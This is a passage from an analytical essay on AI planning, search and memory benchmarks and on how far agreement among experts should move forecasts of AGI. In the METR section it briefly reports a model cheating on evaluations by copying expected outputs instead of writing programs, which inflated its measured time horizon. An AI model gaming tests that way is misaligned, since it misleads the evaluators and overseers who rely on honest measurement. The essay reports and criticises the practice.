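Comparing the two LLaMA models comes closest here to testing the effect of scale alone. The larger has nearly six times as many parameters and did much better on the ordinary problems, but almost no better on the disguised ones. That supports the narrow claim that bigger pre-trained models were not learning to plan in general. OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, only four months before GPT-5, and Corrêa and colleagues attribute the large improvement between them to GPT-5's training for problems that require reasoning.

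The first reasoning model, o1-preview, was much less reliable outside the test on which it scored 98%. Its success rate dropped to 24% on 110 longer problems. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave it 100 problems with no solution, it recognised 27 as unsolvable and produced a full but impossible plan for 54. It also cost $42 per hundred problems, compared with less than $2 for each of the older models. An ordinary planning program solved all 600 small problems in about a quarter of a second each.

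Memory of familiar problems doesn't seem to account for much of Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the disguised tasks, though its written reasoning shows that it often recognised such a problem behind the random names. It consistently recognised four of the eight domains and never recognised the other four. With the disguise, it lost seven tasks in each group, out of 104 in the recognised domains and 141 in the others. If memory explained its success, the disguise should have hurt it much more in the unrecognised domains.

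Gemini's lead over the planning programs is also uneven. It solved 44 of 45 tasks in one domain, compared with Scorpion Maidu's 23, but only 16 in another, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and they say conventional programs still have a decisive advantage in finding the shortest one. These programs run on a single processor core, while a leading language model needs a cluster of specialised chips.

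Other tests have given less favourable results. In mid-2025, the best reasoning models in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) succeeded on 63.4% of problems. In *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel and colleagues, 2026), most models scored below 65% on questions about actions and plans, and often failed to identify which actions were possible in a given situation. In *SokoBench* (Monti and colleagues, 2026), a test based on simplified versions of the box-pushing game Sokoban, performance fell steadily once a solution needed more than 25 moves. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 15 of Corrêa and colleagues' 45 Sokoban tasks, though Scorpion Maidu solved only 22.

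*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most confusing results. On four sets of PlanBench problems, Google's small Gemini-3-flash solved 97% to 99% without help, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 7% to 49% without help and 90% to 100% with an external planning program. GPT-5.4's failure may have more to do with its settings than with a general limit on language models, because GPT-5-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, averaged 77% on the same problems without help, compared with 28% for GPT-5.4. Someone who looked only at GPT-5.4 would miss this and conclude that language models still can't plan and need the kind of help Kambhampati recommended.

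Kambhampati's group was right that the models of early 2024 couldn't plan by themselves, but as a general claim about language models this is now false for problems of this kind. Their argument about checking has held up better. They argued that models can't improve by criticising their own plans and training on the results, because the criticisms are unreliable. Developers got round this problem by using automatic checks to score answers during reinforcement learning. Separate programs were useful as checkers, but mostly in training, and the trained model could then often plan without them.

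### Longer tasks

METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is broader evidence about planning. The paper fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon is the task length at which that curve reaches one half. The measure is relevant to planning because a programming task that takes a person a whole day usually has many steps that depend on one another. Such a task also requires knowledge and care, so a longer horizon doesn't show which ability has improved.

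This only works well if the model fails a good number of long tasks. Once it solves most of them, the point where the curve crosses 50% depends on a few results or lies beyond the longest task in the set.

Cheating makes the estimates even less reliable. A model might cheat, for example, by finding and copying the expected output instead of writing the program. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model it had tested with the same software. According to R&D World, the model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five working years). METR said it didn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

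METR published a new version of its tests on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new set contains much longer tasks, which deals with part of the earlier problem. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. But according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the human times for the new tasks are estimates, so the newest horizons may depend partly on how accurate METR's guesses were.

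### Search

Researchers who say that language models lack search often have AlphaGo in mind. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that he is very interested in hybrid systems of that kind. Tree of Thoughts is an attempt to get the same effect by prompting. Software prompts a model to suggest several possible next steps and rate them, then continues from the best. Kambhampati and colleagues were sceptical of such attempts. They argued that the "tree" was mainly a way to produce varied prompts and had no deeper connection to search.

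An explicit search needs a list of legal moves, a way to work out what each move does, and a reliable way to tell when it has succeeded. Go has all three. DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, got them in mathematics by writing its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. With the help of a geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard at that year's Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold standard with proofs written in ordinary language. Aristotle, a system from the start-up Harmonic, also reached gold standard by searching for formal proofs in Lean. The problems were different each year, but the OpenAI and DeepMind results suggest that a model can do very well in mathematics without an explicit search through formal proof steps.

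When o1 came out, Valmeekam and colleagues guessed that OpenAI, which hadn't published its method, had built something like AlphaGo, with chains of thought as the moves. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained its own reasoning model, R1, and reported that it had tried Monte Carlo tree search without much success. Simpler reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers, was enough for the model to start going back over its own work.

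This learned habit looks a lot like search. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2025) describes an experiment in which models only had to translate a problem into code for a separate program to solve. Reasoning models often tried to solve the problem themselves, listing possibilities and backtracking when one failed. That can be very wasteful. Ten meetings that could each go in any of eight time slots have more than a billion possible timetables, but a program needs only the meetings, the slots and a few rules to start looking for one that works.

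Models are also poor at using the results of their checks. In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026), four reasoning models spent most of their effort checking and revising their work, but more than 90% of the revisions didn't change whether the answer was right. Some of this effort may be worthwhile, since it is useful to confirm a correct answer. But AlphaGo used every position it examined to improve its estimates, while most of the models' revisions corrected no mistakes.

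Newer models can also write a search program when they need one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test in which Astra could run its own code while playing unfamiliar games. In a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols. It compared the programs' predictions with what happened on the screen. People who think AGI needs explicit search could cite this as support because Astra used it, though those who think scaling is enough could reply that nobody had built the search into the model.

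### Memory and lasting learning

The amount of text a model can read at once grew from about 2,000 tokens for GPT-3 in 2020 to a million for a Google model by 2024. Developers have also added files in which a model can keep notes, and software that summarises old parts of a conversation to make room for new ones. None of this changes the model's weights.

Results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much these additions can do. The test is a collection of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions the player needs with the number people need. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, connected the model to the games through two different programs, called harnesses. In its standard harness, the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The second uses OpenAI's tools, which preserve the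 model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and condense long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% in the first and 99.9% in the second.

The best score with OpenAI's tools also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's tools and its reasoning turned off, far more than it scored at maximum reasoning without them. Repeatedly working out the rules doesn't seem to make up for not remembering them.

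OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages when the record grew beyond 175,000 characters. After they changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. They estimate that the average human tester scored 48%.

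Both the new model and better memory handling clearly contributed to Astra's success. News reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. About 55 of the 92 points therefore came with the new model and 37 with the better memory handling, though the exact split depends on which change you count first.

ARC Prize had expected efficient learning to remain a dividing line between people and AI. Before launching the test, it recorded about 500 members of the public playing the games. With OpenAI's tools and its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, its weights did not change as it played, which makes Amodei's doubt that AGI needs continual learning more plausible. The result also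 counts against the idea that models always need far more experience than people, although Astra had been trained on a vast amount of text before it played its first game.

But the test covers only a small part of what Hassabis and Karpathy mean by learning. The notes last for one game, and the next game starts without them. A new employee has to remember for years what she learned in her first month and use it on problems nobody had foreseen. ARC Prize itself says that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world, and that it isn't claiming Astra is AGI.

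Learning that lasts in a model's weights was still unsolved at the start of 2026. Google had just released a feature called Personal Intelligence, which Hassabis described to Kantrowitz as "the first baby steps" towards an assistant that knows its user. He said the deeper change he wanted, in the model itself, "has not been cracked yet". Cursor's autocomplete model does learn from use, but from many people's combined data. Astra's results in September came from better use of its context, so they don't show that anyone has solved this problem.

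### Do the tests exaggerate?

These scores may overstate what models can do, because developers know which tests matter and a model may have seen the questions in training. OpenAI stopped relying on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because its audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems before. The audit also found errors that made scores too low. Of 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions.

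FrontierMath had errors too, and Epoch AI's corrected version of June 2026 fixed mistakes affecting 42% of all its problems. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a model that scored 5% would have scored about 9% on the rest. The correction could therefore account for only a few of the more than 90 points that models have gained on Tier 4 since then.

The more important worry is that benchmarks are likely to show progress where it is fastest, because they need answers that a program can check, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks with such answers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that people share METR's chart, which measures software tasks, as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers.

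METR's November tests included tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks resemble the parts of research that Hassabis says are missing, such as deciding which question is worth asking.

Kirgis and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A later run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome. Two papers are too few to give a success rate, and researchers may judge a machine harshly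 when it works on their own question. Still, the test is much closer to real research than a set of puzzles with known answers.

In September 2026, OpenAI released figures on how its own researchers use AI. More than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. An intervention could be anything from a one-line clarification to a complete change of plan, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the work people did. But tasks counted as successful at OpenAI often included human help, so they are weaker evidence of ability than successes on a benchmark, where the AI works alone.

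Part of the gap that Naam found between test-based horizons and real work comes from how METR measures time. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the job, and he notes that an expert who knows the code well might finish up to ten times faster. Applying the full factor of ten would shrink his gap from 33 to 41 times to about three to four times. That is still large, but it amounts to less than a year of progress at the current rate of improvement.

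People who use the models every day can also overestimate them. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, Infobae reports. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

The scores exaggerate how much of a researcher's job AI can do without help, but not how much the abilities that critics chose to test have changed. In 2024 the critics' evidence was that models failed at stacking blocks, and it would be unfair to replace that test with open-ended research only after models had passed it.

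### Why both sides say they were right

Marcus saw the Apple paper as confirming warnings he had given for years, and he cited Kambhampati's criticism of reasoning models in support. Corrêa and colleagues write, based on the planning results, that the question of whether language models can plan "is settling", in the models' favour. Each side has good evidence for part of its position.

| Ability | Was it missing? | Does AGI need it? | Was scaling insufficient? | How long did progress take? |
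|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Early models were weak, and newer ones still fail on very complex problems | Not tested | Depends on whether new training methods count as scaling | From about 3% to 95% on ARC-AGI-2 in 16 months |
| Planning | Yes in early 2024, much less so now | Not tested | Size alone barely helped on disguised problems | Seven months to the first big gain |
| Search | Models had no explicit search, but they now backtrack in prose and write search programs | An explicit tree seems unnecessary for many tasks | Reinforcement learning supplied an expensive substitute | No clear deadline to test |
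| Lasting learning | Still missing from the weights | Doubtful for short tasks, open for long jobs | Open | No solution announced by January 2026 |

The critics were right that the gaps existed, and in planning they had shown this with careful experiments when others relied on impressive examples. They were also right that making pre-trained models larger wasn't closing every gap. Those who expected progress to continue were right that language models weren't a dead end, since reasoning models are language models that developers train differently and give longer to answer.

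The terms "scaling" and "language model" were vague enough that nobody had to change their mind after the result. Valmeekam and colleagues called o1 a large *reasoning* model and described it as fundamentally different from earlier language models, so its success didn't refute their claims about those models. Amodei defined scaling broadly, so by his definition the same success came from scaling. A bet on whether the next OpenAI model would solve 90% of the Blocksworld problems would have had a clear winner.

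The critics' diagnoses held up better than their remedies. Kambhampati and colleagues wanted outside programs to check a model's plans each time the model was used. That still helps some models and is still the cheaper choice for many planning problems, but the best models can now do without it on tasks that had seemed to require it. Using the checks in training made the most difference, and an investor who had accepted the diagnosis in 2024 and put all her money into hybrid planning systems would have missed that method.

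The word "cannot" also didn't indicate how long a limitation would last. Kambhampati's group published its paper in February 2024, and by September o1-preview was solving 98% of the simple problems in the group's own tests. Progress on the disguised problems took longer, and on the very long ones longer still. Models now do about as well as the best planning programs on both, roughly two years after the paper said they couldn't plan.

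## How much should agreement move a forecast?

Three quarters of the researchers who answered AAAI's questions on AGI doubted that scaling current approaches would produce it. Suppose that a reader had no opinion beforehand and gave the claim "scaling is not enough" a 50% chance. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how far the survey should move her:

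odds after = odds before × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that scaling is not enough, then sees a survey in which a large majority of researchers say it is not. Suppose also that a majority this large had a 60% chance of appearing if scaling is not enough, and a 30% chance if it is. The survey result is then twice as likely if scaling is not enough, so her odds should double from 1 to 1 (50%) to 2 to 1 (67%). But if researchers would have doubted scaling just as often either way, perhaps because they dislike expensive methods, the survey should not change her belief at all.

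Nobody has measured those two probabilities for AI researchers. They depend on how often the researchers are right about this kind of question and how often they agree on a wrong answer.

### The jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem that explains why large majorities seem so convincing. It assumes that each voter has the same probability of being right, which is greater than one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time with three voters, 75% with 11, and 98% with 101.

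The theorem's assumptions give an absurd result when applied to AAAI's survey. If all 475 respondents had answered the question and 76% had doubted scaling, 361 would have been doubters and 114 would not. Each doubter multiplies the odds that the doubters are right by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each of the others divides them by 1.5. The doubters' majority of 247 therefore gives odds of 1.5 to the power of 247, or about 3 × 10⁴³ to 1. Using a more realistic 171 respondents would still give nearly five quadrillion to 1.

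People give expert agreement too much weight mostly because they assume the experts' judgments are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* warns that people can vote in secret, without influencing one another, and still make the same mistakes. Suppose ten doctors each test the same patient for a virus. If something in the patient's body makes the test unreliable, all ten may get a wrong result, even though none of them knows the others' results. AI researchers who fill in a survey alone have still read the same papers and tried the same models, so they may also make the same mistakes.

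Assuming that everyone is equally competent can also mislead. Suppose one expert is right 80% of the time and two others are each right 55% of the time. If they judge independently, their majority vote is right only 70% of the time, so the best expert would do better alone. If only a few people have enough experience of large training runs to judge them well, adding hundreds of other researchers can make the majority less reliable.

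### About five opinions

Correlation, written *r*, measures how far experts' errors move together. It is 0 if one expert's error gives no information about another's, and 1 if their errors always rise and fall together. Suppose *n* experts estimate a quantity, each with an error variance of *s*², and every pair of errors has correlation *r*. The average of their estimates then has an error variance of

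(*s*²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The average of *m* independent estimates has an error variance of *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts who would be as informative as the correlated group:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

This formula comes from *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985). With 475 experts and a correlation of 0.2, it gives 475/95.8, or about five independent opinions. If 76% favour the claim and 24% oppose it, the margin is 2.6 votes. The odds are then 1.5 to the power of 2.6, or nearly 3 to 1, so the reader's belief should rise from 50% to about 74%.

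As *n* grows, the formula approaches 1/*r*, so at this correlation no survey can count as more than five independent opinions. A survey of 171 people counts as 4.9, and doubling the sample from 475 to 950 adds only 0.02.

The table shows what a reader who started at 50% should believe under other assumptions, with 475 respondents and 76% in favour.

| Correlation | Independent opinions | Each right 55% of the time | Each right 60% | Each right 70% |
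|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19.2 | 88% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 9.8 | 74% | 89% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 5.0 | 63% | 74% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 56% | 63% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 54% | 59% | 68% |

How far a reader should move also depends on the size of the majority and her starting point. Under the same assumptions, a 76% majority should move a reader who started at 50% to 74%, one who started at 20% to 42%, and one who started at 80% to 92%. If the people who skipped the AGI questions were evenly split, doubters would be only 59% of the sample, and the reader who started at 50% should move only to 59%.

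These figures are a rough guide, because Clemen and Winkler's formula is for numerical estimates, such as a forecast of next year's sales, and "76% of five opinions" has no exact meaning. But a model designed for votes gives a similar answer. Suppose the evidence that a whole field shares supports the right answer 69% of the time, and 76% of experts follow that evidence whether or not it is right. Each expert is then right 60% of the time, with a correlation of 0.24 between any two experts being right. If 76% of experts support a claim, either the claim is true and the evidence is good, or the claim is false and the evidence is misleading. The odds are 69 to 31, so the reader's forecast should move to 69%. The formula gives 71% for the same correlation.

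In this second model, a survey of five million experts would be no better evidence than a survey of 475. The Stanford Encyclopedia likewise says that large groups in general can't do better than the evidence their members share. The 69% is also the hardest input to estimate, because nobody has counted how often a field's shared evidence misleads it about a method, as it did in the perceptron case.

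### Where correlation comes from

Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, model an expert's opinion as a weighted average of several pieces of evidence plus random error. Opinions become more similar when the pieces of evidence are correlated, when experts share more of them, and when experts weight them similarly. The correlation within the evidence matters most. For example, when a software agent stops following its instructions halfway through a task, one researcher may see a memory failure and another a planning failure. Their diagnoses sound like separate findings, but both are based on the same event.

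Studies have found high correlations between experts' judgments in several fields. In one, 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine estimated how many pages it had sold in each of 14 years. They all used the same five kinds of information, and the average correlation between their estimates was 0.60. Broomell and Budescu also cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling.

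The formula needs the correlation between experts' errors, which not every such figure measures. The statistician Roger Cooke points out in *Wisdom or Madness* that forecasts of the same thing are bound to resemble each other, as when everyone predicts a large number for the volume of a volcanic eruption. Cooke (2025) therefore looked at where the true value fell within each expert's own range of uncertainty, using 40 panels that had answered questions with known answers. On this measure, the average correlation between experts was 0.39. If AI researchers are similar, a reader who started at 50% should move to about 63%.

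A low correlation can also be misleading, because random error can hide a shared view. In Broomell and Budescu's model, two experts who give equal weight to all the same evidence have a correlation of 1/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the variance of their random error divided by the variance of the opinion they would hold without it. If *d* is 4, the correlation is only 0.2, although they would agree completely without the random error. Averaging the opinions of many such experts removes that error and leaves a single shared view.

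Forecasting methods can also agree without being independent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and it takes their agreement as a stronger signal because it treats the methods as independent. The Metaculus forecast, for example, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. But survey respondents and Metaculus users reacted to the same new AI models, and people who bet on AGI can read the surveys. The shift is therefore better evidence that those AI models were impressive than that three separate methods have found the same date.

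### Learning what colleagues think

People also influence one another directly. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which 144 participants answered factual questions and could revise their answers after seeing other participants' estimates. The answers became more alike and the participants became more confident, but the group's collective error did not shrink. The truth also tended to end up nearer the edge of the range of answers, so the range would have misled an outsider about where to expect it.

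Later work suggests that influence can also help. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that the effect of influence depends on how people's first estimates are distributed and on whether a few people have most of the influence. Discussion also gives each person more evidence. If an engineer tells an academic about a failed training run, their opinions become more correlated, but the academic's opinion also becomes better informed.

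AI research has a few very prominent researchers, and a survey can be almost impossible to interpret if respondents copy them. Suppose each of 475 respondents has a 45% chance of repeating one famous researcher's view and otherwise judges independently. Suppose also that everyone who judges independently, including the famous researcher, is right 60% of the time. The correlation is again 0.2. If scaling is not enough and the famous researcher is right, about 78% of respondents should say that scaling is not enough. If scaling is enough and the famous researcher is wrong, about 67% should say that it is not. A result of 76% would still be very strong evidence that scaling is not enough.

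If the chance of copying is instead 60%, the expected shares become 84% when the claim is true and the famous researcher is right, and 76% when it is false and she is wrong. The same survey result would now be strong evidence for the opposite conclusion. Nobody knows to within 15 percentage points how often AI researchers copy one another, so this model can't justify much confidence in either direction. A survey could reduce the problem by asking respondents what they had tested themselves and where they had first heard their main argument.

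### Selection, access and money

Correlation makes a large survey equivalent to fewer independent opinions, and bias can make even independent opinions weak evidence. Suppose each researcher has an 80% chance of saying that scaling is not enough if that is true, and a 70% chance if it is false. If both cases are equally likely, each researcher is right 55% of the time. A 76% majority is about midway between the shares expected in the two cases, so if the survey counts as five independent opinions, it should raise a reader's forecast that scaling is not enough only from 50% to 50.5%.

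One source of bias is that researchers' beliefs about scaling influence where they work. A researcher who thinks larger models will produce AGI has good reason to join a company that can afford to train them. One who thinks they won't is more likely to stay at a university or start a company with a different method. These beliefs therefore affect which surveys reach a researcher, and AAAI's mostly academic sample may have had a majority of doubters because doubters are more likely to work at universities.

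People inside the companies also see different evidence. A new ability will probably exist first within the company that developed it, and outsiders may have to wait to test it for legal or commercial reasons. An engineer who has used an unreleased model may be unable to say what it did.

This difference makes the engineers' opinions especially valuable. Broomell and Budescu cite the psychologist Robin Hogarth, who showed that adding an expert who makes a group's opinions less correlated can help more than adding the most accurate expert available. Suppose the opinions of 100 engineers at the leading companies have a correlation of 0.2 with one another and none with the academics' opinions. Surveying them would add the equivalent of 4.8 independent opinions, nearly as many as the AAAI survey provides. The real correlation between the two groups is surely above zero, but the engineers would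 still add far more than another 475 academics.

The people with the best access often gain from a particular answer. Amodei and Altman lead companies that need investors to expect fast progress. LeCun's company builds world models, so it benefits if investors decide that language models are a dead end. Sutton and Javed have their own company to promote, and so does Sutskever. Several founders tell some version of the story that is most useful to a new laboratory, which is that something important is missing from today's models and researchers can find it within a few years.

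LeCun's stake in his company doesn't make his argument false. He argued for his approach before he founded the company, and presumably founded it because he believed the argument. But if he would say the same thing even if he were wrong, then by Bayes' rule his statement is weak evidence, though the reasons he gives may be good ones and anyone can check them. A statement that goes against the speaker's interests, such as Amodei's concession about learning on the job, usually deserves more weight. Prediction markets reward accuracy with money, but bettors can have conflicting interests too. A wealthy investor could accept a loss on an AGI bet if moving the market price helped the rest of her holdings, particularly when few other people are betting.

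### When expert intuition is trustworthy

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, known for demonstrating errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, known for studying skilled professionals, tried to work out where they disagreed about experts and found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they conclude that an expert's intuition deserves trust if two conditions hold. The environment must contain regular signs of what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with rapid, unambiguous feedback.

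Nurses in neonatal intensive care met both conditions. They could detect a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases found a set of signs the nurses had learned to recognise, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. By contrast, when Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army as a young man, he felt sure he could tell who would do well, but his assessments had almost no predictive value. He saw this in the training school's results and still felt just as sure about each new candidate.

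AI researchers work in conditions where skill can develop, at least for some of their claims. A researcher can change a small model's training data, retrain it, and see within days whether it makes fewer errors. She can do this hundreds of times, so her sense of what helps small models is probably good. She can also check in minutes whether today's best model makes a certain mistake. However, the models change every few months, unlike the signs of infection in a newborn, which stay much the same.

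The conditions for reliable expert judgment are much weaker for the claim that scaling is not enough. The largest training runs take weeks or months, and few people have made the main decisions on more than a handful. The feedback is also ambiguous, since both sides took the success of reasoning models as confirmation of their view. Experts have had no feedback at all on when AGI will arrive. Poker players also face uncertainty, but they can learn from the results of the thousands of hands they have played.

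Kahneman and Klein wrote about intuition, and some technical claims rest on stronger evidence. Minsky and Papert proved that a single-layer machine couldn't do certain things, but they had only an intuition that more layers wouldn't help. Someone weighing an expert's opinion about scaling should ask which parts come from experiments or proofs and which come from intuition about where the research is going. The expert's confidence won't help them tell the difference, as Kahneman felt certain about officers whose careers he couldn't predict.

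### Reasons to defer anyway

Someone who distrusts experts but has no training in machine learning will probably still form her opinion from interviews with the same few researchers, along with news reports that get some details wrong. In the 2022 forecasting tournament described earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the gap between the 3rd percentile and the 50th. The questions covered several subjects besides AI, but there is little reason to think the public would do better on questions about neural networks.

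Discounting the experts also doesn't justify believing the opposite. If taking their agreement at face value would move a reader from 50% to 74%, but she decides it is worthless, she should stay at 50%. To end up at 26%, she would need to think that AI researchers are right only 40% of the time, which would make their agreement evidence against whatever they agree on. The history of AI includes some famous mistakes, but it doesn't support a rate that low.

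Agreement based on shared evidence can still be reliable. Chemists agree almost completely about the structure of water, and the correlation between their opinions doesn't make the structure doubtful. The historian Naomi Oreskes argues in *Why Trust Science* that a consensus deserves trust when it has come through rigorous peer review. The claim that current models don't learn durably from experience comes fairly close to that standard, since researchers have tested it and published the results. They have done much less to test the claim that scaling will never fix the problem.

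In Cooke's panels, agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel would perform. The experts who agreed with the others tended to be the better ones when the panel was accurate on the whole, and the dissenters tended to be better when it was inaccurate. Cooke concedes that this is hardly surprising, but it means an outsider can't use agreement to tell whether a panel is accurate.

### From a belief about scaling to a date

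Suppose the reader accepts the argument and raises her probability that scaling is not enough from 50% to 74%. Her forecast for AGI should change by less than that, because the missing pieces may arrive quickly. Assume that if scaling is enough, AGI has a 60% chance of arriving within five years. If scaling is not enough, the optimist described earlier, who expects each of two breakthroughs to take three years on average, would put the chance at 50%. The pessimist, who expects each to take an average of ten years, would put it at 9%.

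| Chance of AGI within five years | Before the survey | After the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthroughs take three years on average | 55% | 53% |
| Breakthroughs take ten years on average | 35% | 22% |

The survey changes the forecast by about two percentage points under the optimist's assumption and by 12 under the pessimist's. The difference between the two rows is larger than either change, and AAAI's question about scaling provides no evidence about which row is right. Agreement that something is missing should therefore change a forecast little unless there is also evidence about how long it will take to find.

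### Weighting experts by their record

One way to improve a panel's forecast is to give more weight to members who have proved reliable. Cooke developed the best-known method. A typical panel has 11 experts. For every uncertain quantity, each expert gives a middle estimate and the two values that she thinks the truth has a 5% and a 95% chance of falling below. She also answers about 14 calibration questions from her field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon find out.

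The organisers then check how often the true answer fell within her 90% ranges. It should do so on about 12 or 13 of the 14 questions. If it does so on only seven, she gets little or no weight, because a well-calibrated expert would have less than a one in a thousand chance of doing so badly. The method then combines the remaining experts' full ranges, not just their middle estimates.

Cooke reports that across 49 panels, the combined forecasts had an average error of 2.2 times the true value when he weighted experts by performance and 3.8 times when he weighted them equally. Averaging the experts' middle estimates gave an average error of more than 1,400 times the true value, because an occasional wild guess outweighed all the other answers. Cooke was assessing his own method, which is a reason for some caution, but *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* found something similar in a different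 task. Each additional expert improved the average by less, and the largest improvement came from keeping only those who did well individually.

The right calibration questions are hard to find for AI. An expert might predict next year's benchmark scores very well by extending a line on a graph, but her accuracy would be little evidence of how well she judges methods. Weighting experts by short-term accuracy also wouldn't have favoured either side in the 2022 tournament's disagreement about long-term risk.

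Questions about unpublished experiments would test forecasters better. A company could describe a test that its current model fails, train a model ten times as large by the same method, and ask the panel to predict the new score before announcing it. If a panelist were well calibrated on 14 such questions, their forecast about whether scaling is enough would deserve some extra weight. But companies have little reason to reveal such results, and Anthropic has already redacted much of what METR learned at the company.

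### A date for each missing ability

*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* proposes another approach, asking for separate forecasts of continual learning, world models, hierarchical planning and the other missing abilities that Hassabis listed in an interview. Immediately after listing them, Hassabis said that AGI was probably three to five years away. The post's writer finds this hard to understand, since researchers have worked on most of these problems for decades, and guesses that separate forecasts would lead many people to predict later dates for AGI.

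Multiplying the forecasts for separate abilities can mislead if those abilities depend on each other. Suppose an expert gives each of five necessary abilities an 80% chance of arriving by 2030. If their arrivals are independent, the chance of having all five by then is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If one discovery would supply them all, the chance is 80%. Treating experts' opinions as independent when they aren't causes the same kind of error. A better survey would ask for conditional forecasts, such as the chance of having good long-term planning by 2030 if someone has solved continual learning by 2028.

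The expert would also need to say whether AGI requires each ability. If she gives continual learning a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 but thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI can do without it, her doubts about continual learning should lower her AGI forecast much less than if she thought it was essential. Her answers might show that she expects notes and long contexts to be good enough substitutes, which an interviewer would not learn by asking only what is missing.

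Separate forecasts would also give experts some of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein say they need, because anyone could soon check a 2027 forecast about whether AI can remember a user's preferences. An organiser could then use the early results to weight the same experts' forecasts for later abilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly recommends that governments decide in advance which events would make them reconsider. One of its examples is AI completing several-week software projects without help.

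### Combining opinion with trends

Energy technology is a useful comparison because many forecasts of its costs can be checked against what happened. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares experts' forecasts for six technologies with forecasts from simple statistical models. Some models used Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. At 20%, a device that cost $100 costs $80 after one doubling and $64 after two. Others used a version of Moore's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year.

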